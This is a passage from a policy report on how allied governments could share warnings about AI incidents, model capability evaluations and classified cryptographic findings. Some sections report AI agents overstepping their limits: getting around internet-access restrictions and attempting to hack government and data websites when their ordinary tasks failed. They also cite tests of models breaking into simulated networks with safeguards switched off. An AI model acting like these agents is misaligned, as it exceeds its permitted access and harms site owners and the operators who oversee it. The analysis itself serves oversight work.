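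Sending both reports at once means the two governments may react before they have spoken to each other, and the company has to answer two sets of questions during its busiest hours. The home government may occasionally have a good reason to hold a notice back, for instance if police are about to arrest someone who has stolen a model. It could then ask for a delay of a fixed number of hours and give the allies its reasons afterwards.

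A capability finding, such as the cryptographic weaknesses, has no single victim, and its details are dangerous in themselves, so the developer should report it to its home government first. The agreement should then set a time limit for that government to warn the others, because the developer can't easily bypass it to warn them itself.

### When the warning comes from outside

Developers usually see an AI hazard first, but Gomez and colleagues point out that they have the least incentive to report it. Victims, testers, researchers and journalists can fill some of the gap, and for some events they are the only source. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that intelligence services and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

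The Australian case shows how much outsiders can find. The website urlquery.net scans web addresses for security threats and keeps public records of the scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had been using the site to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March. In May and June, agents tried to hack three data providers: Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Their tasks had nothing to do with hacking, but they tried it after ordinary ways of getting the data failed. The attempts were small and apparently unsuccessful, though the public records are incomplete.

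This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation that the activity at the institute had looked like ordinary public access. Cable and colleagues published their evidence of a hacking attempt at almost the same time as OpenAI notified the institute. If a developer misjudges an event or describes it too favorably, an outside report may be the only correction a government gets.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described crude, failed attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national library and archives, drawing partly on a Portuguese web archive. Researchers had found no case in these records of agents reaching non-public information. But *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), based on 48 hours of work with public data, found that agents had got into staging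 environments, the test versions of websites. It also found that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so it couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The two investigations used different evidence, and only the developer's and victims' records could settle how far the agents got.

Allies shouldn't have to wait for a developer to volunteer answers while an incident may be continuing. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that OpenAI's agents might still have been active in September, possibly targeting a cryptocurrency exchange.

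Like the WHO, a hub could have the power to ask a government to verify an unofficial report. The hub would first check that the report was plausible, then ask the developer's home government to reply within 24 hours. The government should be allowed to reply that it doesn't know yet, as long as it then sends updates. In the meantime, the hub would pass the report, marked as unconfirmed, to any governments whose systems might be at risk, so they could start checking their own records. If the home government refused to answer, the hub could share what it had with all members.

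A rival company or a hostile state could abuse this power by sending in false reports, and a leak could damage a developer that had done nothing wrong. The hub should therefore record who supplied each report and how strong the evidence is, and keep the developer's name confidential until someone confirms the report. It should also treat each type of source differently. Victims can supply server records. Outside testers may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the law should override for serious incidents. A journalist may refuse to identify a source, so an article gives the hub good reason to ask questions but is weak evidence on its own.

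Investigators trace an agent by comparing what the affected organisation can see, such as the time of each request, its source address and what was requested, with activity that a developer has already admitted. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not make the same direct link for the New Mexico attempt.

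A match of this kind is reason to ask the developer, but it isn't proof, since different agents can behave alike and a human could imitate one. Confirmation has to come from the developer's logs. The developer can answer far more easily if the request gives the exact time and target than if it has to search months of records. Because the developer has a stake in the answer, a government evaluator should be able to inspect the matching logs.

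Tracing sometimes fails. When agents send requests through other websites, the victim's records show those sites' addresses instead of the agents' own. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes one case from October 2026 in which both the model and its operator are unknown. In another, researchers identified models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families that had tried to get past restrictions on websites. MiniMax and GLM come from Chinese companies, whose records no allied government could demand. If a model's weights can be downloaded, even its developer may not know who ran it. The hub would then have no one to ask for confirmation, but it could still tell its members what the agent was doing and what kinds of site it targeted.

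## Sharing evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Allies cannot detect a dangerous capability from abroad until somebody uses it, so they have to learn about it from a *capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do something harmful when asked. The government that holds the result must decide how much to share, and the government that receives it must work out what it means for its own hospitals and ministries.

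### What a test result contains

An evaluation produces a score, such as the share of attempts in which a model completed a simulated attack. To interpret the score, an ally needs to know four more things:

- the tasks, including how hard they were and whether the model could have met them in training
- the *elicitation*, which is the effort testers put into drawing the ability out with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time
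- whether the developer's safeguards were on or off
- the exact version of the model, since developers keep changing a model while others test it

The choice of tasks alone can more than halve a score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze that relays OpenAI's figures. The model may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

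An ally needs results from tests run both with a model's safeguards on and with them off. Tests with safeguards on show roughly what an ordinary customer could get out of the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests with safeguards off show what could be done by a thief with a copy of the model, or by an agent inside the laboratory like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

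Versions of the same model can also differ. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack built by Britain's AISI, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The improvement was probably real, because the later version also passed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed. But an ally that received only the scores from The Last Ones should not have been sure.

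### AISI's test of the Astra models

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as AISI's hardest to date and the results as a rapid advance since April.

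An ally that heard only "12 out of 12" could easily misread the result. The conditions in the table come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Condition of the test | What an ally might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the cyber safeguards and tested a version from before the release | Any customer can use the model this way |
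| Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching | The model can avoid detection |
| A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | The model can get in from the open internet |
| AISI did not plant a route for the models to find | The model followed a trail the testers had left |
| The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 | A typical attack takes five hours |
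| GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, computing or different prompts | Older models can't do this |

The set-up error probably changes the meaning of the score most. AISI had intended the models to start with less access to internal systems. They had no login details, but they began roughly where a hacker would be after first getting into the network. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can move through a fairly well-defended network, and weaker evidence that they can enter one from outside. A government worried about movement within a network would limit what an intruder can reach from one machine, while one worried about break-ins would start with the systems that face the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

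Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a pass shows only that a model can do at least that much.

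*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates frontier models, reached a more reassuring conclusion. It found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, since Irregular's hardest targets may have been better defended than Zero Energy, or the foothold may explain the difference. Irregular also measured how well the model evades detection, which AISI's network couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Someone with both reports would suspect that the new model was much better at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection.

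The two reports also show why evaluators should test an older model alongside a new one. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On Irregular's simulated network attacks, the score rose only from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, because the test was nearly too easy for the older model and left little room for improvement. An ally can see this limitation only because both testers included GPT-5.6 Sol.

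OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI said its results support this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The label is easier for a minister to use than a score, but developers write their own definitions, so "critical" at one company may not match the top level at another.

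A finding about one company's model is an early warning about others. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and AISI later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. Still, an ally that learned about Astra in November 2026 should probably plan for attackers being able to run a similar model, without safeguards or monitoring, in less than a year.

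### From safety institutes to a measurement network

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, giving governments that test models a common forum. NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, its first chair. Sharing information was one of the network's four priorities. Members promised to share research findings and the results of their own evaluations only "as appropriate", so each can choose to share nothing.

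American, British and Singaporean testers led the Network's first joint exercise. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on academic knowledge, how often it made things up and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can affect the results. That is a reason to report the method with every score, since two allies could get different results for a model's hacking ability without either making a mistake. The exercise did not test how allies would share secret findings, because the model was public and the topics were harmless. Later exercises tested AI agents, including on some cybersecurity tasks.

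By February 2026, members had renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The membership was the same, but the group now focused more narrowly on how to measure what advanced AI can do. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and include estimates of uncertainty. The members had not agreed on what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold.

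The American government describes its aims in the Network more politically. CAISI, the US evaluator, takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests there, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Any government would pursue its interests in such a group, but smaller members still shouldn't treat the Network as a neutral warning service.

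The Network completed its first guide to best practice in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for outside evaluators and covers which tests to choose, how to make results comparable, how to draw out a model's abilities and what records to keep. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), comparability depends on the settings under which the model produces its answers and on how testers score them. If members follow the guide, governments will find foreign test reports much easier to understand.

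Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about a test's purpose and method, while holding back material such as cyber and weapons datasets or successful jailbreaks. Publishing that material could help someone misuse a model. It could also make the test unreliable, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. The same questions would help a government decide what to send an ally.

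All of this improves how members test models and write up the results. The Network's public accounts of its meetings describe no exchange of unpublished results about a dangerous capability. Members may well exchange some privately, but a group that meets a few times a year to discuss measurement is a poor channel for urgent news.

### A proposal for what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the Network. If sharing a piece of information would build trust, consensus or testing capacity, officials then ask whether it could be commercially sensitive and whether a leak could threaten national security or help someone build more capable models. They share the information if both answers are clearly no, and withhold it from the Network for now if either is yes. If neither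 answer is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the Network |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for evaluations and for managing risk | Test results after release | Access to unreleased models |
| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Model weights and other company secrets |
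| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Thurnherr's main worry about companies is that, where they cooperate voluntarily, a developer that sees its secrets shared abroad may stop giving them to its own government's institute, and the institute may not know what to ask for. She also worries that if a detailed result leaks, a rival or a criminal can learn which line of research is worth pursuing. She allows that institutes might share some of the information in the third column with individual trusted allies.

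This scheme is a problem for a warning system because it puts the most urgent information, results from before a release, in the category that members don't share. That choice was defensible for a network of ten members with very different security arrangements, and in early 2025, when models could do much less. But the category is too broad. The statement "This model can take over a well-defended network, and its developer plans to release it next week" reveals much less than the full test report. Thurnherr recommends that later work split the categories more finely, and the first split should separate the conclusion from the evidence.

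### Washington asks to go first

AISI has early results to share only because developers voluntarily give it access. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those developers to delay Britain's access.

The US government had already intervened in access to new models earlier in the year, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest frontier models. A White House official replied that the administration does not grant approval for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

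The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

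Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described this as part of a pattern, with Anthropic declining to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The security argument has some merit, since fewer people can leak or misuse a model's abilities while the home government repairs its own systems. But American officials can make those repairs while Britain tests the model, so the argument supports strict confidentiality better than making Britain wait. There may also have been a political motive. President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и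 разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Reuters got no immediate comment from the White House or the two companies (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The change seems to have taken effect. According to Constantin, AISI was able to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, between 10 and 13 November.

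OpenAI published its own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing. If American agencies had needed even one week alone with the model first, Britain would probably have tested it after its launch. Anyone can test a model after launch, but only the public version with its safeguards on, and by then governments have lost the chance to prepare.

The request was apparently not a legal order, yet Anthropic seems to have complied. A company that needs the White House's goodwill has little reason to refuse, and Britain had no enforceable legal right to the models. Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, so other evaluators would have even less to bargain with. The EU is in a somewhat stronger position because its AI Act allows it to test models, although a developer could respond by launching later in Europe.

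Countries without a strong evaluator depend on others' consent at two stages. The US government can discourage the test, and if the test goes ahead, the evaluator, often bound by promises to the developer, can decline to share the result.

### The agreement between Britain and Canada

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. They agreed to set up regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds that they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

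Naming a channel for sensitive reports improves on the Network's promise to share "as appropriate", because officials won't have to look for a secure route during an emergency. Staff exchanges could also help, since a Canadian who has worked at AISI will know whom to call and how to read its reports. But the published text has no deadline, no list of findings that must be shared, and no commitment beyond exploring joint evaluations.

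The agreement also can't give either country access to an American model. If Washington made the same request again, Britain would have less to tell Canada. The agreement is mainly useful for sharing results AISI already holds. It would be more useful if Britain negotiated permission to pass on the main conclusions whenever it arranged access with a developer.

### Five ways to share a test

Allies can share evaluations in several ways, and most of them work better together.

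| Option | What the ally gets | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing conclusions | A short statement of what the model can do and under what conditions | Permission from the developer or a legal power to share | The ally can't check it |
| Sharing methods | Tasks, software and scoring rules | Trust that they won't leak | Of little use without access to the model |
| Joint testing | A result that several governments helped produce | Agreement on methods beforehand | Slow |
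| Parallel access | Separate results from several evaluators | Consent from the developer and, in practice, its government | Few countries have enough skilled testers |
| Advance notice | Time to prepare before release | A developer that says when it plans to launch | Release dates change, and the notice may say little |

For speed, the best option is to send allies the conclusion in advance. If AISI had sent them a paragraph on 13 November, they would have had it four days before OpenAI's safety report and 18 days before AISI's own publication. AISI may have warned some of them privately. It would have needed to tell them that the model could take over a hardened test network from an initial foothold, that AISI had turned off the safeguards, and that the release was close. A cyber security agency could have used this to tell hospitals and power companies to check their internal defences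 first.

Receiving governments would have to take such a paragraph on trust. Parallel access reduces that problem because an ally's own evaluator can confirm or dispute the finding. It also makes the alliance less dependent on one government's account of its own companies. In the most realistic version, two or three capable institutes would each test the model and share their conclusions with the other allies. They could run the tests on the developer's own computers, so the developer would not have to send the weights abroad.

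The US government may again insist on getting access first. Allies could offer it a fixed head start of perhaps three days, after which the other evaluators would get access automatically unless the home government gave a written reason for a short delay. This would accommodate the wish to secure American systems while preventing a temporary wait from becoming a refusal. Developers would have to include the extra days in their launch plans, which they will dislike when they are racing competitors.

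Joint testing is too slow for a model that will launch next week, so it is best used to prepare for such cases. Every few months, allied evaluators could each run their own tests on the same older model, publish how far their scores differed and find out why. They would then know how to interpret one another's results when an urgent finding arrived. Sharing methods has a similar long-term benefit, especially for countries that are still building an institute.

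#### Leaks

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and some test methods are instructions for getting dangerous behaviour out of a model. This is a good reason to share methods with only a few evaluators that have strong security. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion, because the developer often announces it within days. OpenAI announced in its public safety report that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical level. A leak four days earlier would have been embarrassing, but attackers would have learned little from it that they weren't about to learn anyway.

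The reply is less convincing for a capability the developer does not plan to release or announce, such as finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Allies may then have to accept a vaguer conclusion and fewer recipients.

#### Commercial harm

Launch dates and unpublished test results are valuable to competitors, and an early report of a failed safety test could lose a company customers. Since access to models is mostly voluntary, a developer that felt betrayed could stop offering it, and everyone would know less. Evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving out details of how the model works, showing the developer the text in advance and letting it correct factual errors within a day, but they should not give it a veto. A government could also promise to keep the information away from its industry ministry and from any company it supports.

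None of this fully answers the objection as long as developers can stop cooperating. A legal duty to give evaluators access before release would answer it, but that duty would have to come from the developer's home government or from a market too large to abandon. Until then, evaluators will sometimes have to delay a warning to protect their relationship with a developer, and allies should know that they do this.

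#### Duplicated work

If three institutes test the same model, scarce experts may end up answering the same question three times. The computing for 12 runs would cost only about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Preparation was the larger burden, since AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy network. Allies could avoid most of that work by sharing the network with trusted evaluators.

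Evaluators should still not all rely on the same test. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing can leave every institute with the same approach and the same blind spots, as the set-up error illustrates. If three governments had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on identical copies of Zero Energy, all three would probably have given it the same unintended head start and taken their agreement as confirmation. At least one evaluator should therefore use a test it built separately, even if that test is smaller and less realistic.

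## Handling classified and commercially secret findings

A government can usually send an ally the conclusion of a test while holding back the evidence. For the most dangerous findings, it may want to keep even the conclusion secret, for any of four reasons.

A finding may be sensitive because attackers could learn from it what to try, a risk that fades once defenders have replaced whatever is vulnerable. It may also reveal a source, for instance if officials learned from an intercepted message that a hostile laboratory's model has the same capability. A source can stay sensitive for decades, but an ally receiving the report rarely needs to know what it was. The finding may expose how a company trains its models or when it plans to launch one, information its competitors could use. The home government may also want to use the capability itself against another country's computers or codes.

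Officials can keep dangerous details, sources and company secrets confidential by leaving them out of the warning. But if they plan to use the capability themselves, they have a reason to send no warning at all, because the capability stops working once its targets defend against it. They can hide this motive by saying they are protecting dangerous details, sources or company secrets.

### Where the rules add delay

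Suppose an American agency wants to tell Canada about a finding based partly on a company's test and partly on British intelligence. Under *originator control*, whoever supplied secret information decides who else may see it, so the agency has to ask Britain before it can tell Canada. Britain would share much less without this rule, but the agency needs another permission for every extra source. If three originators each independently reply within a day 80% of the time, all three will reply within a day only about half the time.

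The law also protects a company's trade secrets, and an American official who discloses them without legal authority commits a crime. But a company can agree in advance which facts its government may share, while an intelligence agency protecting a source will seldom do so.

| Rule | What it requires | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Originator control | Permission from whoever supplied the information | One slow reply holds up the whole message |
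| Security clearance | A government background check on everyone who sees the secret | Checks often take months, so people need them before the emergency |
| Need-to-know | A work reason for each cleared person | The sender has to guess which foreign experts would be useful |
| Tear-line | A point in a secret report below which a less sensitive version can be detached | Someone has to write that version and get it approved |
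| Traffic Light Protocol | A colour label that says how far a message may travel | Very little, until a recipient wants to pass the message on |

Security clearances are a particular problem for AI warnings because the people who could fix a weakness often don't have them. Few hospital security staff or AI researchers do. Japan's clearance system for economic security secrets, which can include sensitive technology, began only in May 2025.

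Cyber security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol every day to mark how widely a message may be shared. Red messages are only for the people who receive them. Recipients may share amber messages with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green messages may go to the wider community of defenders, and clear ones to anyone. A duty officer can choose a label in seconds, but no law enforces the labels. They also don't replace classification, so marking a secret report amber doesn't make it safe to email.

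A tear-line takes longest when someone has to write it after the report is finished. If the analyst drafts the two together, the originator can approve them together. Australia's signals intelligence agency routinely clears secret material for release. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency used declassified intelligence to warn organisations of suspected hacking more than 1,100 times in the year to June 2026, about three times a day. Suspected hacking is easier to describe safely than a new method of attack, but an agency that issues warnings this often is unlikely to need weeks to write a tear-line.

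### What is known about the cryptography warning

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography raised most of these problems at once. The companies told the US government first. They explain in a joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so there is no faulty product for one company to repair.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives more detail but does not name his sources. In his account, private talks had been going on since the summer. At least three laboratories, including Google to a lesser extent, told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This does not mean that the companies had found or reported the specific weaknesses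 by the summer.

It is much less clear what anyone outside Washington knew. In the table, the British entry comes from Martin's report on the NCSC. The entry on companies combines *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) with *« On nous a briefés »* ("We were briefed") (Baba Aissa, 2026). The Australian and French entries come from *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) and *IA et cryptographie* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026).

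| Who | What is publicly known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The NCSC had heard through classified channels by 3 December | The date of the briefing, and whether it included the method |
| Large technology companies | Eight backed the US government's call on 2 December, and the headline quotes the industry as saying it had a briefing | When the briefing took place and what it covered |
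| Australia | An agency was urging a faster move to post-quantum encryption by 3 December | Whether Washington had briefed it |
| France | The national cyber security agency saw no immediate operational threat and kept a 2030 target for sensitive systems | Whether Washington had briefed it |

There is no public account of a briefing for any other ally, though some may have had one in secret. If the governments of Japan and Germany did not, Apple and Amazon may have known more on 2 December than those governments did.

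That day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also issued guidance that day telling operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that are common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum encryption, the NSA suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

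The agency did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list, and none of them had approval for national security systems. Officials and the companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the method of attack and the dates of discovery.

By 3 December, experts were reading the list for clues about which algorithms were in danger and which were still sound, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Le message est assez clair quand on lit entre les lignes »*. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspected that a family of methods called 256-bit elliptic curves was in danger, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*. The same article says two sources told the Financial Times that RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online banking, was not broken. This fits Valsorda's guess but doesn't confirm it. Keeping the names secret protected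 very little if he is right, and some defenders may have started with the wrong systems if he isn't.

The length of the delay is also an inference. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused such research at the NSA's request, with Anthropic pausing in October. If a serious finding caused Anthropic's pause, the public warning followed 32 to 62 days later. But the pause may have been a precaution about a whole line of research, and Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) says the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for one.

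### When a government wants to keep the flaw

The NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, so it can use a finding like this for defense or for attack. There is no public evidence that it tried to keep these weaknesses for itself, and VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. However, Cornelißen relays a New York Times report that the agency has spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret. Geo News reports that the NSA is also considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant AI code-breaking result.

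An older case shows how long a company and the NSA can keep such a secret. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became an American standard discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made their design resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA, they agreed not to publish their reasons for the design, because these would have revealed the technique and ended the United States' lead in cryptography. Two Israeli cryptographers independently discovered the technique and published it in 1990. By then, the Japanese telephone company NTT had designed a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be very vulnerable to the same attack. Secrecy preserved the American lead for about 16 years, but it also meant that a company in an allied country unknowingly designed a weak cipher.

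The United States has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a software or hardware flaw that isn't publicly known, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies weighs the value of using it against the danger of leaving it unfixed, then decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. The rules, published in 2017, allow one working day to notify the other agencies, five for their replies and seven to settle disagreements. If the board chooses disclosure, it aims to tell the maker within seven more. These steps add up to 20 working days, plus any wait for the board to meet, which it normally does once a month but can do sooner in an emergency.

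Keeping a flaw secret can hurt allies badly. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned the company in early 2017, when it feared that someone had stolen its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it to build the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The trusts could have protected themselves by installing the fix, so the NSA was not solely to blame, but an earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so.

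This process fits AI findings poorly. When a weakness is in the mathematics, there is no single manufacturer to notify, and defenders may need years to replace the affected method. The board normally reviews a decision to keep a flaw secret only once a year, and other developers' models may find the flaw in the meantime. Agreements with companies or foreign partners can also exempt a flaw from the process, so a promise to protect a developer's secrets could prevent review of the finding. Britain's similar process starts from a presumption of disclosure, but intelligence officials lead it, and neither country gives its allies a vote.

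In a review designed for an alliance, the default should be that allies get at least a notice of what to defend. An agency that wants to withhold even that should have to give its reasons in writing to someone outside the intelligence services, and do so again every 30 days. Governments will resist this because an ally can often guess from the notice what the sender was planning to use.

### Trusting someone else with a secret

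In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a government often wants to expose another state's violation of international rules but fears revealing how it found out. An international body can solve this problem if it can receive the evidence, keep it secret and still act on it.

Carnegie and Carson draw their main evidence from the International Atomic Energy Agency. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme, and the agency began to accept intelligence from governments and to protect it better. In 1993, its board met in closed session to view American satellite images of suspected nuclear sites in North Korea. They collected data on such disclosures and on every known case of nuclear proliferation, and found that better protection of intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear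 facilities.

The changes came as the Cold War ended and inspections became stricter, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to secrecy. The data also can't include disclosures that remain secret. The bigger difficulty for AI is that the governments in the study wanted to expose someone else. The United States gained from showing that North Korea was cheating, but it might gain nothing from telling allies what an American company's model can do, and it could lose a useful weapon.

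A body that depends on other countries' intelligence also sees only what they choose to share, so a well-informed government can quietly influence its work. The body can counter this influence if it has its own experts. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and within weeks the agency established that they were forgeries. A hub for AI findings would similarly need staff who can test the claims it receives, as well as secure storage for them.

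In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), James Igoe Walsh examines distrust between sharing partners. A government can't easily tell whether its partner is withholding, distorting or leaking intelligence. Walsh argues that states often solve this through hierarchy. A powerful state offers intelligence, money or protection in return for the right to direct and inspect part of the weaker partner's intelligence work, as the United States did in West Germany after the Second World War. He found that EU members, which lack such a hierarchy, withhold intelligence from one another despite their shared institutions.

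Walsh's case studies are better evidence of how hierarchy works than of how often states need it. An AI alliance would probably be hierarchical, with Washington inspecting how Ottawa or Canberra stores secrets. That would reassure Washington about leaks. But Canada couldn't inspect the NSA in return to find out what it was withholding, so hierarchy would do little about withholding, the problem that worries receiving governments most.

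### One finding in three versions

In a hypothetical case, testers discover that an unreleased model can break into Brand X remote-access gateways, which staff use to log in to their employer's network from home. With its safeguards off, the model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts by combining two unknown flaws. The developer plans to launch it in three weeks. The home government has also heard from an informant that a hostile state's laboratory is close to the same result.

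The public version needs to be something that people can act on without learning where to attack:

> AI is making it easier to break into remote-access gateways. We know of no attacks of this kind so far. Turn on automatic updates, require a second login step, and keep access records for at least 90 days.

The restricted notice goes to allied focal points and to organisations that run the gateways. It carries the stricter amber label and says what to defend:

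> An AI model can break into Brand X gateways, versions 7 to 9, without a password. There is no fix yet, but we expect one in about two weeks. Until then, switch off the web login page or let only known addresses reach it. Look for administrator accounts created since 1 November. Assume others may soon be able to break in the same way. You may share this with colleagues who need to act on it. We will send an update within 48 hours.

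The notice's sentence about others passes on the informant's warning without revealing the informant's existence. The notice also leaves out the developer's name and the launch date, so it contains few commercial secrets.

The secret annex holds the rest: the two flaws and how the model combined them, the test conditions, the developer and its launch date, and the informant's report with an assessment of its reliability. Only cleared people in a few governments get it, mainly those who can check the finding or must decide how much to spend on defence. The informant's report should be on a separate page of the annex, so that a technical expert can read about the flaws without seeing it.

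The restricted notice is still a risk, because the advice to switch off the login page shows attackers where to look. Before sending it, the home government could give the draft to a specialist who doesn't know the secret and see how much that person can guess in an hour. If the specialist guesses too much, the writer can broaden the advice. Naming five brands instead of one gives attackers five places to search, but also gives defenders roughly five times as much work.

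The NSA's December list may have been broad partly for this reason, though nobody has confirmed it. The agency could make it broad because its own networks were not supposed to be using any of the listed methods, so removing them all was worthwhile whichever one was weak.

The home government should send the restricted notice within hours and the annex later through secure channels. An ally without cleared staff can then start defending itself at the same time as Britain. Governments that write the annex first and then extract a notice from it will lose days waiting for approvals.

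### What secrecy costs

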